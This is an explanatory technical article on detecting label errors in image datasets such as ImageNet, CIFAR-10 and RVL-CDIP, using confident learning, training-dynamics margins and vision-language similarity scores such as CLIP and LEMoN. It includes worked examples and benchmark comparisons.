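# Detecting label errors in training data with vision-language models and confident learning

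## Label errors and how a detector is scored

Supervised image classifiers learn from labeled examples, and in most large datasets some of the labels are wrong. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have built automated methods to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has more than a million training images and a validation set of 50,000 that researchers use to compare classifiers.

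In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and present a photograph of a suspension bridge and a cliff, labelled "pier", as an obvious error. To catch it, an automated method would have to detect that the photograph resembles pictures of suspension bridges far more than pictures of piers. That alone is not quite enough, because a picture can contain both a pier and something more conspicuous. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) show another image labelled "pier", for which their relabelling lists a dock, a speedboat, a sandbar and a seashore as well as the pier. That label is correct, so a method that flagged it because "seashore" fitted better would be raising a false alarm.

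The *given label* is the one recorded in the dataset ("pier" for the bridge). The *true label* is the one the example should have under the labelling rules ("suspension bridge"). A *label error* is an example whose given label differs from its true label. A *detector* is any automated method that flags probable label errors or ranks examples by how likely they are to be label errors.

### What counts as an error

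These definitions depend on the labelling rules, and ImageNet's rules were minimal. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* how the builders collected images from the web for each class, then asked crowd workers to confirm that the named object was present, without showing them alternative labels. Workers asked this way can accept a school bus as a "passenger car" or a feather boa as a "quill", two mistakes that Beyer and colleagues found. Both are plain errors because one class clearly fits the object and the dataset records another.

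Many other doubtful labels are incomplete or belong to ambiguous images. One validation image labelled "computer mouse" does contain a mouse, but also a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other objects with their own classes. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the validation images, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%. Other images remain ambiguous even on close inspection. An expert who examined the "mink" class for Kisel and colleagues could not identify the species in 30% of the images, for instance because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden.

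Sometimes classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) treats each of these pairs as a single class, along with "monitor" and "screen". Cases where one class contains another are harder to handle. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) accepts the prediction "tusker" for an image labelled "African elephant" but not the reverse, since an image labelled "tusker" might show a boar. A detector that flags a laptop labelled "notebook" has found a fault in the class list, which changing the label would not fix.

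A detector's score depends heavily on how one counts these cases. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five crowd workers review each of 5,440 ImageNet validation images that a detector had flagged. They counted 2,916 images as errors because fewer than three workers chose the given label alone. Among these, a majority chose the detector's suggested label for 1,428 images, neither label for 293, and both labels for 597. The remaining 598 had no majority. If all 2,916 count as errors, 54% of the flags were right. If the images with a majority for both labels and those with no majority don't count as errors, the share drops to 32%.

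### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is the general name for wrong labels considered as the product of some process. One can describe the process by the probability that an example receives given label *i* when its true label is *j* and its content is *x*:

p(given = *i* | true = *j*, *x*)

MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a lecture in a course on data-centric AI, sorts noise by what this probability depends on. With uniform random noise, every wrong class is equally likely, as if annotators sometimes clicked at random. With class-dependent noise, the probability depends on *i* and *j* but not on *x*. In the lecture's example, many boars are labeled "pig", but no missiles or keyboards are. With example-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the content of the individual image. Kisel and colleagues suspect this kind of noise in ferret labels, because people often photograph ferrets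 indoors or with humans, and the setting may sway the annotator. Error detection methods usually assume class-dependent noise, which is much more realistic than uniform noise and doesn't require the strong assumptions about the data that example-dependent noise would.

A *systematic error* is a mistake repeated in the same direction across many examples, often because the labelling rules were unclear. The term overlaps with class-dependent noise but emphasizes the common cause. ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class is an extreme case. When Kisel and colleagues had the validation images relabelled, only 2% of the labels (one image) were correct, and 80% of the images showed domestic ferrets. WordNet, the lexical database behind ImageNet's classes, lists "ferret" as a synonym for "black-footed ferret", so the annotators who accepted pet ferrets were arguably following their instructions.

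RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, drawn from the archives of tobacco litigation. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote the missing criteria, checked every page against them and found error rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Uniform noise would have produced roughly equal rates across categories. When mistakes are repeated, a model trained on the data can learn them and predict the same wrong labels, which makes the errors harder to detect.

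### Where labels come from

Most labels in a modern computer vision project pass through several stages before training. Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation*. A model first produces provisional labels or boxes (machine pre-labelling). Human annotators then correct them and add what the model missed, and a reviewer accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back. A detector can run after any of the three stages, at points Kothari and colleagues call T0, T1 and T2.

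Projects vary this pattern. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents a tool in which an object detector and a vision-language model produce the first labels and a person corrects them. A separate verification model then sends uncertain cases to a second human review. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production system that relies less on people. A multimodal model labels each video, and the system accepts the label if the model is highly confident. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and if the two disagree, a second person labels it and the majority decides. The developers chose not to replace the people with more models because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first, which defeats the purpose of a vote.

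Volkov and colleagues also gave their seven annotators model suggestions, then began a second pass with stronger models once the guidelines had settled. They had expected to finalize the guidelines in advance, but found many of the difficult cases only during labelling.

### What wrong labels do

Wrong labels harm both training and evaluation. In training, errors that repeatedly mislabel one class as another can teach the network a false rule. Errors scattered evenly over a thousand classes are less of a problem, because the correct class remains the most common label for any given kind of image. The MIT lecture quotes several papers in support of the fairly common view that neural networks tolerate label noise if the dataset is large enough. It objects, apparently correctly, that their results assume uniform noise, which real datasets seldom have.

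In evaluation, a wrong label counts against a model that gives the correct answer. Larson and Leach estimate that about 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels are wrong, yet the best published model has a reported accuracy of 98.8%. If the test pages are as badly labelled as the rest, a model that always gave the true label would score about 89.5%. To score 98.8%, a model would have to reproduce most of the wrong labels.

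Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller saw a similar effect in ImageNet when they compared 34 classifiers on only the validation images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The ranking hardly changed over the whole validation set, but they expect label errors to cause more trouble in ordinary commercial datasets, which tend to be noisier.

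Label errors affect benchmarks of difficult images more. Their builders often keep only the images that existing classifiers get wrong, but a classifier can be marked wrong because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied such a filter to ImageNet's validation set. The study used 103 classifiers, 66 of which were trained with ImageNet's own labels. Of the images that all 66 missed, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

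### Two kinds of evidence

That result also indicates how a detector can work, since a classifier's failure to predict the given label is evidence against the label. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced the method of that name, which counts confident disagreements between given labels and a classifier's predictions. The predictions must be *held-out probabilities*, meaning class probabilities from a model that did not train on the example, because a network that has seen the bridge with the label "pier" may have memorised it. The method needs no description of the classes and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, for text or audio as well as images. However, the classifier learns what a pier looks like largely from the dataset's own labels.

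The other family of detectors uses a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model trained on images and text together, to look for a mismatch between the image and the words of its label. Some VLMs convert images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together when an image and a text match. *LEMoN* (2024) uses the distance between the two embeddings as its basic signal of a label error and adds two terms based on the nearest neighbours of the image and of the text. Other VLMs generate text, and a model of this kind can serve as a *VLM judge*, which is shown the photograph and asked whether "pier" is right. Either approach can work without training on the suspect dataset, but the results depend on the wording of the class name. ImageNet's "sorrel" class contains horses. In a test by Kisel and colleagues, OpenCLIP, an open VLM of the embedding type, recognised 0% of them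 under the name "sorrel" and 98% under "common sorrel horse".

### Precision, recall, F1 and false positive rate

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. A detector flags 60 examples, and 40 of the flags are correct. Everything else follows by subtraction:

| | Given label wrong | Given label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
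| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are real label errors:

precision = 40 / 60 = 66.7%

*Recall* is the share of all real label errors that the detector flags:

recall = 40 / 50 = 80%

*F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / (0.667 + 0.8) = 0.727

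The *false positive rate* is the share of correctly labelled examples that the detector flags by mistake:

false positive rate = 20 / 950 = 2.1%

The false positive rate looks very good here even though a third of the flags are wrong, because correct labels outnumber errors by 19 to 1. For the same reason, precision changes with the dataset's error rate. Accuracy is even less informative, because this detector scores 97% (970 of 1,000 labels) and one that never flagged anything would score 95%.

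Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall leaves errors in the dataset. Expert reviewers in the study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller spent an average of 67 seconds on each image. At that pace, reviewing the 60 flagged examples takes a little over an hour, including 22 minutes on the 20 false alarms, while checking all 1,000 labels would take more than 18 hours. Reviewing only the flagged examples leaves 10 errors in the dataset. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, which may not suit a project in which a missed error does far more harm than a minute of extra review. Most detectors score each example, so the user can lower the threshold to flag more, which usually raises recall and lowers precision.

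All four measures require knowing the true labels. Guo had two human relabellings of ImageNet's validation set to compare, a newer one by Volkov and colleagues and an older one by Beyer and colleagues. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the given labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% according to the older one. The two agree on whether the given label is right for only 86% of the images.

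Guo then scored two VLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 292 randomly chosen images. He treated the newer relabelling as the truth and counted a flag only when both judges called the label wrong. Precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.47. The older human relabelling, scored as if it were a detector on the same images, had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56. One careful human relabelling, judged against another, thus raised more false alarms than the models did. A detector's modest precision may therefore reflect disagreement about the labelling rules as much as a weakness in the detector.

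## Running confident learning

Confident learning takes the given labels and a held-out predicted probability of each class for every example. It then counts and sorts these values, which took Northcutt and colleagues about three minutes on an ordinary processor for ImageNet. It outputs a list of flagged examples and an estimate of how many labels are wrong for each pair of classes.

### Held-out probabilities

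Cross-validation is the usual way to get held-out probabilities for a training set. Four-fold cross-validation splits the dataset into four parts, trains a classifier on three of them and records its probabilities for the fourth. This is repeated until each part has been held out once, so every example has probabilities from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label.

Skipping this step can hide nearly every error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10N, which pairs the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, 40% of these labels are wrong. After 40 passes through the data (epochs), the classifier had memorised 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing its predictions with the given labels exposed only 1% of the errors.

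A classifier trained on other data can also be used, since it hasn't been fitted to the suspect labels. Northcutt and colleagues checked WebVision, a set of more than a million web images, with a network already trained on ImageNet, so they didn't need cross-validation.

### Thresholds and the confident joint

Here p(*j*; *x*) is the held-out probability that example *x* belongs to class *j*. An example's *self-confidence* is the probability of its given label. A simple detector would flag every example whose most probable class differs from its given label. But classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others, especially when some classes are much larger, and this rule then favours the classes whose probabilities the classifier overestimates.

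Confident learning therefore sets a threshold for each class, equal to the mean self-confidence of the examples with that label:

t_*j* = mean of p(*j*; *x*) over all examples with given label *j*

An example counts as a member of class *j* if p(*j*; *x*) ≥ t_*j*. For example, a photograph labelled "dog" counts as a cat if the classifier assigns it a probability of "cat" at least as high as the average for photographs labelled "cat".

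These counts fill a table called the *confident joint*, C. The entry C[*i*][*j*] is the number of examples with given label *i* that count as class *j*. Diagonal entries count labels that appear to be right, and each off-diagonal entry counts suspected errors of one kind, where class *j* was labeled *i*. The table omits examples that reach no threshold, which makes the counts less sensitive to images that the classifier cannot confidently assign to any class, such as those of objects outside the class list.

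Sometimes an example reaches two or more thresholds, which Northcutt and colleagues call a collision. They count it once, under the most probable of the classes whose thresholds it reaches. For example, if the thresholds are 0.40 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", an image with probabilities of 0.42 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" reaches both and counts as a dog. For collisions, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead picks the most probable of all the classes. The results differ only when the most probable class misses its own threshold while at least two others reach theirs.

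The rows of C usually add up to less than the number of examples with each label, because some examples reached no threshold. The next step, calibration, scales each row up to its known total and converts the counts to shares of the dataset:

Q[*i*][*j*] = (C[*i*][*j*] / sum of row *i* of C) × n_*i* / n

Here n_*i* is the number of examples with given label *i*, and n is the size of the dataset. Q estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels, so Q[*i*][*j*] is the estimated share of the dataset that has label *i* and should have label *j*. The off-diagonal entries sum to the dataset's estimated error rate.

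### A worked example

Take ten images, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog", with these held-out probabilities:

| Given label | p(cat) | p(dog) | Most probable class | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | dog |
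| dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | cat | neither |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | cat |

The thresholds are the mean self-confidences:

t_cat = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.68

t_dog = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.61

No image can reach both, because its two probabilities add up to 1 and the thresholds add up to 1.29. The confident joint is:

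| | Counts as cat | Counts as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 1 | 3 |

The "cat" row already adds up to 5. The "dog" row adds up to 4, so calibration multiplies it by 5/4, which gives 1.25 and 3.75. Dividing everything by 10 gives Q:

| | True label cat | True label dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Labelled dog | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The estimated error rate is 0.100 + 0.125 = 0.225, or 22.5%. This is slightly more than the 20% of images in the off-diagonal cells because calibration divides the uncounted image between "cat" and "dog" in the same proportions as the counted images in its row.

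Confident learning flags two images, the last in each group. Comparing each label with the most probable class would also flag a third, an image labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.55 for "cat". Confident learning doesn't flag it because 0.55 is well below 0.68, the average probability of "cat" that the classifier gives to images labelled "cat". An unusual dog might also get a probability of 0.55 for "cat", so the probabilities alone can't show whether the label is wrong.

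One weakness of the thresholds is that wrong labels lower them, so an image needs a lower predicted probability to count as a member of a class with more errors. In the example, the threshold for "cat" would be 0.825 instead of 0.68 without the mislabelled image in the "cat" group.

Thresholds can increase or reduce the number of labels flagged. If the threshold is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", an image labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" counts as a dog, even though "cat" is the more probable class. In ImageNet's training set, Northcutt and colleagues counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles with the thresholds and 494 without them. On a sample of a million Amazon reviews with star ratings, the thresholds reduced the number of flags from about 291,000 to 246,000.

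The largest off-diagonal entries can also reveal problems in the class list. ImageNet's ten largest include "tub" for "bathtub", "corn" for "ear", and "maillot" for "maillot". The last pair appears because the list contains two classes with that name.

### Turning the estimate into flags

Northcutt and colleagues describe five ways to choose which examples to flag. Their baseline flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label. The default variant flags the examples in the off-diagonal cells of C, as in the worked example.

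The remaining variants use Q to set how many examples to flag, then rank the examples to choose which ones. *Prune by class* adds up the estimated errors in each row of Q and flags that many examples with the lowest self-confidence. *Prune by noise rate* works cell by cell, flagging the n × Q[*i*][*j*] examples with the largest difference p(*j*; *x*) − p(*i*; *x*) for label *i* and class *j*. The most conservative variant flags only the examples that both rules select. MIT's lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* give a simplified version of the cell-by-cell rule that ranks by p(*j*; *x*) alone.

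In the worked example, prune by class would flag one image labelled "cat" and 1.25 labelled "dog", which rounds to one. These are the same two images as before. On larger datasets the variants flag different images, mostly borderline examples.

Since reviewers may not get through the whole list, the order matters too. Northcutt and colleagues recommend sorting by the *normalized margin*, which compares the given label with its strongest rival:

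margin = p(given label; *x*) − largest p(*k*; *x*) among the other classes *k*

The two flagged images have margins of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a reviewer would see the one labelled "cat" first. If the reviewer had time for a third image, it would be the doubtful dog, which has a margin of −0.10.

### When the method is exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the off-diagonal cells of the confident joint contain all the label errors and nothing else. Q then matches the true joint distribution, apart from rounding.

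The idea is easiest to see with a perfect classifier. Suppose a dataset has 100 dogs and 100 cats, and that annotators label 10% of the dogs "cat" and 20% of the cats "dog", regardless of what each picture looks like. A classifier that had learned these rates perfectly would give every dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog", including the ten with the wrong label. It would give every cat 0.8 for "cat". The label "cat" covers 80 cats and 10 dogs, so its threshold is

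t_cat = (80 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 90 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.77 for "dog". Every dog reaches the threshold for "dog" and misses the one for "cat", and every cat does the reverse. The method therefore finds exactly the 30 wrong labels.

This works because the threshold for "dog" is a weighted average of the rates at which each true class receives that label. If dogs receive it at the highest rate, their rate must be at least the threshold, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

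Real classifiers are imperfect, so the more general theorem allows an error in every probability. The dog images above have a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.77, so an error of up to about 0.13 doesn't push them below it. An error shared by the whole class moves the threshold by the same amount, so only the variation from image to image has to stay smaller than this gap.

The theorem thus depends on three main conditions:

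- The noise depends only on the true class, and not on the individual image.
- The errors in the probabilities are small enough that no example crosses a threshold it shouldn't.
- No other true class receives a label more often, as a proportion of its size, than the class it belongs to. The version for perfect classifiers also requires the correct label to be the most frequent one for each true class, which settles collisions. The general version simply assumes that there are none.

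The condition on noise fails for human labels. Li and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 annotations for each of 10,000 images, and used one randomly chosen annotator's answer as the given label for each image. Of the resulting errors, 62% fell on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. People make most of their mistakes on difficult images, where a classifier is also likely to be unsure.

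The bound on the errors therefore tends to fail in the same places. It is also impossible to check, because it compares the classifier with ideal probabilities that nobody knows. Systematic label errors are a further problem because the classifier learns them. On RVL-CDIP, for instance, the default settings catch less than a quarter of the wrong labels that the review in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found.

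The condition on frequencies is the most plausible of the three, because annotators label most classes correctly more often than not. It can fail for individual classes when the labelling rules are unclear or when two classes share a name, as with "maillot".

### Results on CIFAR-10

The original experiments, from 2019, used planted errors in CIFAR-10's training labels. Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of the labels according to randomly generated error rates for each pair of classes. In one version every kind of confusion could occur, and in the other 60% of the possible confusions never did, which is closer to real datasets. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with four folds. The results are averages over ten trials, and each pair of figures gives the version with every confusion first:

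| Variant | Precision, 20% errors | Recall, 20% errors | Precision, 40% errors | Recall, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (confident joint) | 67%, 70% | 86%, 88% | 78%, 77% | 91%, 84% |
| Prune by class | 64%, 65% | 96%, 93% | 76%, 74% | 94%, 85% |
| Prune by noise rate | 65%, 68% | 93%, 94% | 82%, 79% | 88%, 82% |
| Both rules agree | 67%, 69% | 93%, 90% | 82%, 79% | 87%, 78% |

With a 20% error rate, 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. The default variant had a precision of 67% and a recall of 86%, which means it flagged about 12,800 images, of which 8,600 were errors and 4,200 were false alarms. Picking images at random would have a precision of only 20%. The choice of variant mattered less than one might expect, although prune by class found noticeably more of the errors with slightly lower precision.

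These figures are now mostly outdated. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran cleanlab, the method's reference software, on CIFAR-10, again with four folds and 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong. Their classifier was a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Precision was 96%, and the share of images flagged implies a recall of about 97%. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes, which makes them easier to detect. But the better classifier probably still explains much of the improvement.

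### Choosing a classifier and folds

The classifier determines which label errors the method can detect. Northcutt and colleagues used a logistic regression on averaged word features for the Amazon reviews, and most of the top flags were reasonable. The exceptions were sarcastic reviews with one-star ratings, which the method flagged because the classifier ignores word order.

Accuracy matters because the classifier's mistakes cause false alarms. When Li and colleagues ran confident learning on the original labels of CIFAR-10, it flagged 0.3% of them. On CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify, it flagged 4.6%. Some of the flagged labels may really be wrong, since the original labels aren't perfect, but most of the difference presumably comes from the classifier's lower accuracy on CIFAR-100.

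The classifier also needs to be trained on images like the ones it scores. In another test, Li and colleagues trained on ordinary images and estimated the error rate from held-out images that they had degraded with visual noise. The estimate exceeded the training set's true error rate by up to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 29 points on CIFAR-100, although the training labels had not changed. This is a reason to be careful with borrowed classifiers such as the one used on WebVision.

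The predicted probabilities may also be poorly calibrated. They are well calibrated if classes given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. This is separate from the calibration of the confident joint. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) argues that training on wrong labels worsens calibration and so distorts the estimated joint distribution. Northcutt and colleagues expected their thresholds to offset much of this problem, because the thresholds correct for a classifier that is too confident about a whole class.

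In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on 19 text and tabular datasets with linear classifiers. Uncalibrated detectors tended to rate examples from small classes as more suspicious, where the classifier was less confident. In a set of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five examples that one uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspicious were all labelled "spam", but three of those labels were correct.

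Calibrating the probabilities first largely removed this bias. It also lowered the test loss of classifiers trained on the filtered data, for all four detectors in the study. Calibrating on a few dozen extra labelled examples was enough to help, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds. When some of these examples were mislabelled, calibration helped less but did no significant harm. Correcting instead with each class's average probability, which resembles the thresholds of confident learning, had little effect. However, the study's version of confident learning only ranked examples by self-confidence, without the confident joint, so the results don't show how much calibration adds to the full method.

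More folds give each model more training data (75% of the dataset with four folds, 90% with ten) but require more training runs. Northcutt and colleagues used four folds for images and five for the reviews, and did not tune the number. Li and colleagues' four runs on CIFAR took about 23 minutes in total on one graphics card. The extra runs are manageable for a small dataset, but they add a lot of computation when the model is large.

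*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested whether cross-validation is worth the extra training by comparing detectors in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data. In 15 of the 17, the default variant of confident learning missed fewer errors with held-out probabilities than with ordinary training predictions. Several other detectors usually missed fewer with ordinary predictions. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each fold's model is weaker because it sees less data, and that models from different folds may differ in confidence, which would distort a ranking that combines their scores. Ordinary predictions worked only because training stopped before the network had memorised many of the wrong labels.

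### Comparisons with other detectors

Most of the alternatives use information from a single training run. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes one of the best known, *area under the margin* (AUM), which averages the margin between the given label's score and the highest score of any other label over the training epochs. Correct labels tend to have a positive average because similar images train the model to predict the same label. When a label is wrong, the other images of the true class train the model to predict that class instead. AUM flags any example whose average falls below the 99th percentile of a special group of threshold examples.

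*Dataset Cartography* also tracks examples through training and looks for those to whose given label the model consistently assigns a low probability. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) applied this method and confident learning to three Russian text collections. It notes that Dataset Cartography requires training only one model, though for more epochs.

Pickler and colleagues compared the detectors by letting each one select as many examples as the dataset had errors, so a perfect detector would miss none. Their best all-round method was a new combination that averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then takes the margin. The table gives the share of errors each method missed. With "paired" errors, all mislabelled images of a class have the same wrong label, while "random" errors are spread over all the classes.

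| Dataset and error rate | Confident learning, default | Most probable class, held-out | Margin after final epoch | Margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 24% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% paired | 23% | 33% | 12% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 40% | 14% | 16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% paired | 45% | 63% | 30% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors | 28% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
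| Clothing1M, 38% web errors | 42% | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| Food-101N, 19% web errors | 66% | 44% | 46% | 35% |

The averaged margin beat the default variant of confident learning in all 17 settings, and even the margin after the final epoch beat it in 15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to confident learning, which selects a set of examples and doesn't rank the rest. When it flagged too few, the benchmark in effect filled the remaining places at random. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the test, flagging the same number of examples as confident learning had. The averaged margin still missed fewer errors on CIFAR-10 with random errors (14% against 24%) and on Food-101N (40% against 68%), but the difference on Clothing1M was only two points.

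In the table, the thresholds helped only with paired errors. If annotators label a fifth of the dogs "cat", the classifier learns to give real dogs a substantial probability of being cats, which makes the most probable class unreliable. Comparing each class's probability with the average for that class partly corrects this. With random errors, no single wrong class gains much probability, so the thresholds help less and exclude some examples that the simpler rule would have caught.

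Li and colleagues proposed a different kind of detector for models that have already memorised their labels. Their *label-swap* method uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the network's parameters. It measures how that change is distributed over the parameters and ignores its overall size, which shrinks once the network has memorised a label. It then compares the pattern with the average pattern of each class. The method flags an example if relabelling it as the closest other class produces a better fit. They compared it with confident learning on the same 5,000 images from each dataset. Recall in this table is approximate, and for confident learning it follows from the error rate, the share of flagged examples and the precision:

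| Dataset and error rate | Confident learning, precision | Confident learning, recall | Label-swap, precision | Label-swap, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 96.1% | 97% | 98.5% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% to similar classes | 77% | 67% | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% to similar classes | 56% | 67% | 95% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10N, 39% human errors | 92.7% | 81% | 97.3% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100N, 41% human errors | 83.8% | 70% | 96.2% | 45% |
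| Food-101N, 19% web errors | 46.1% | 48% | 74.0% | 50% |

Label-swap was more precise in every row, but confident learning found clearly more of the human errors. Confident learning did much worse when the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as "automobile" for a truck, than when they were random. Annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so the excellent results with random errors are little evidence of how well the method works on real datasets.

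The Food-101N row also shows that an accurate estimate of how many labels are wrong is no evidence that the method has found the right ones. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 19.8%, almost exactly the true 19.2%, yet more than half of its flags were wrong. The estimate was close because, by chance, there were about as many false alarms as missed errors.

Li and colleagues also measured how well each score separates wrong labels from right ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Over 11 noisy settings, confident learning averaged 0.969 and label-swap 0.958, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Label-swap took 14 seconds for 5,000 images because it reuses the trained model. Simpler scores from that model did worse. A vote among each image's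 ten nearest neighbours, found using the model's internal features, averaged 0.73 once the model had memorised the labels.

Timing matters at least as much as the choice of score. After two epochs of a single training run, before the network had memorised much, its ordinary loss (which is high when the given label looks improbable) had an AUC of 0.980 on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 0.967 for confident learning after four additional training runs. The early loss was also slightly ahead on the five other CIFAR datasets where Li and colleagues report both figures. All of these runs started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so two epochs may be too few for a network trained from scratch.

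A project that trains its own classifier anyway can sensibly start by recording the margins during that run, since this adds almost no overhead and did better in the broadest comparison. Confident learning remains useful when only a model's held-out probabilities are available, or when the aim is to learn which classes annotators confuse and roughly how often.

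## Using vision-language models to check class labels and captions

Unlike the classifier in confident learning, a vision-language model (VLM) has learned what a pier looks like from images and text outside the dataset, so it can reject a label even if many similar images in the dataset share the error. It can also check captions, which don't come from a fixed list of classes. But VLMs also make mistakes, and some of these match the errors in the labels.

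### Similarity scores from CLIP

CLIP is a VLM that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs an embedding. CLIP is trained contrastively to match each image in a batch with its caption, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

To check a label, one embeds the photograph and the text of the label, then computes the cosine distance between the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

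d(image, text) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A larger distance means a worse match, so the detector ranks the examples by distance and flags those above a threshold. This method works with any text. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses CLIP to find misspelt, meaningless and wrong labels in a manufacturing dataset.

If the dataset has a fixed list of classes, one can instead compare the image with every class name and convert the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the probability of the given label, which depends on how well that label fits the image compared with the other classes.

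### Why one threshold works poorly

Distances aren't comparable across classes. Suppose correctly labelled dogs have an average distance of 0.72 from the word "dog", and other animals labelled "dog" have an average of 0.78. A threshold of 0.75 separates them fairly well. But if horses have an average distance of 0.79 from the word "sorrel", the same threshold flags most of the correctly labelled horses. Raising it to 0.82 avoids this but misses most of the errors among the dogs.

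The numbers are invented, but OpenCLIP failed to recognise a single horse under the name "sorrel", which suggests that the problem is real. Using probabilities doesn't solve it, because a badly named class still gets a lower probability than any class whose name fits the picture better.

Images with several objects cause a similar problem. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that, in a dataset averaging 2.9 objects per image, CLIP usually responds to only the most conspicuous one. The label "computer mouse" may therefore get a low score when the mouse lies beside a large keyboard.

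Thresholds don't carry over between datasets either. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, scored labels with BLIP, another model that measures how well images and text match. They accepted a label if its probability was at least 0.15 on CIFAR-10, 0.015 on CIFAR-100 and 0.00015 on ImageNet. Equal probabilities across the classes would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the first two thresholds are only 1.5 times chance and the third is below it. Scores like these aren't the probability that a label is right.

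A separate threshold for each class would help with badly named classes. However, flagging the worst 5% of every class, for example, flags the same share of images in a clean class as in one with many label errors.

### How LEMoN adds neighbours

*LEMoN*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, keeps the CLIP distance and adds evidence from similar examples in the dataset. One of its illustrations is a photograph of a train with a caption describing the front view of a plane. The most similar photographs have captions about trains, and the most similar captions belong to photographs of planes, which suggests that the image and caption don't belong together.

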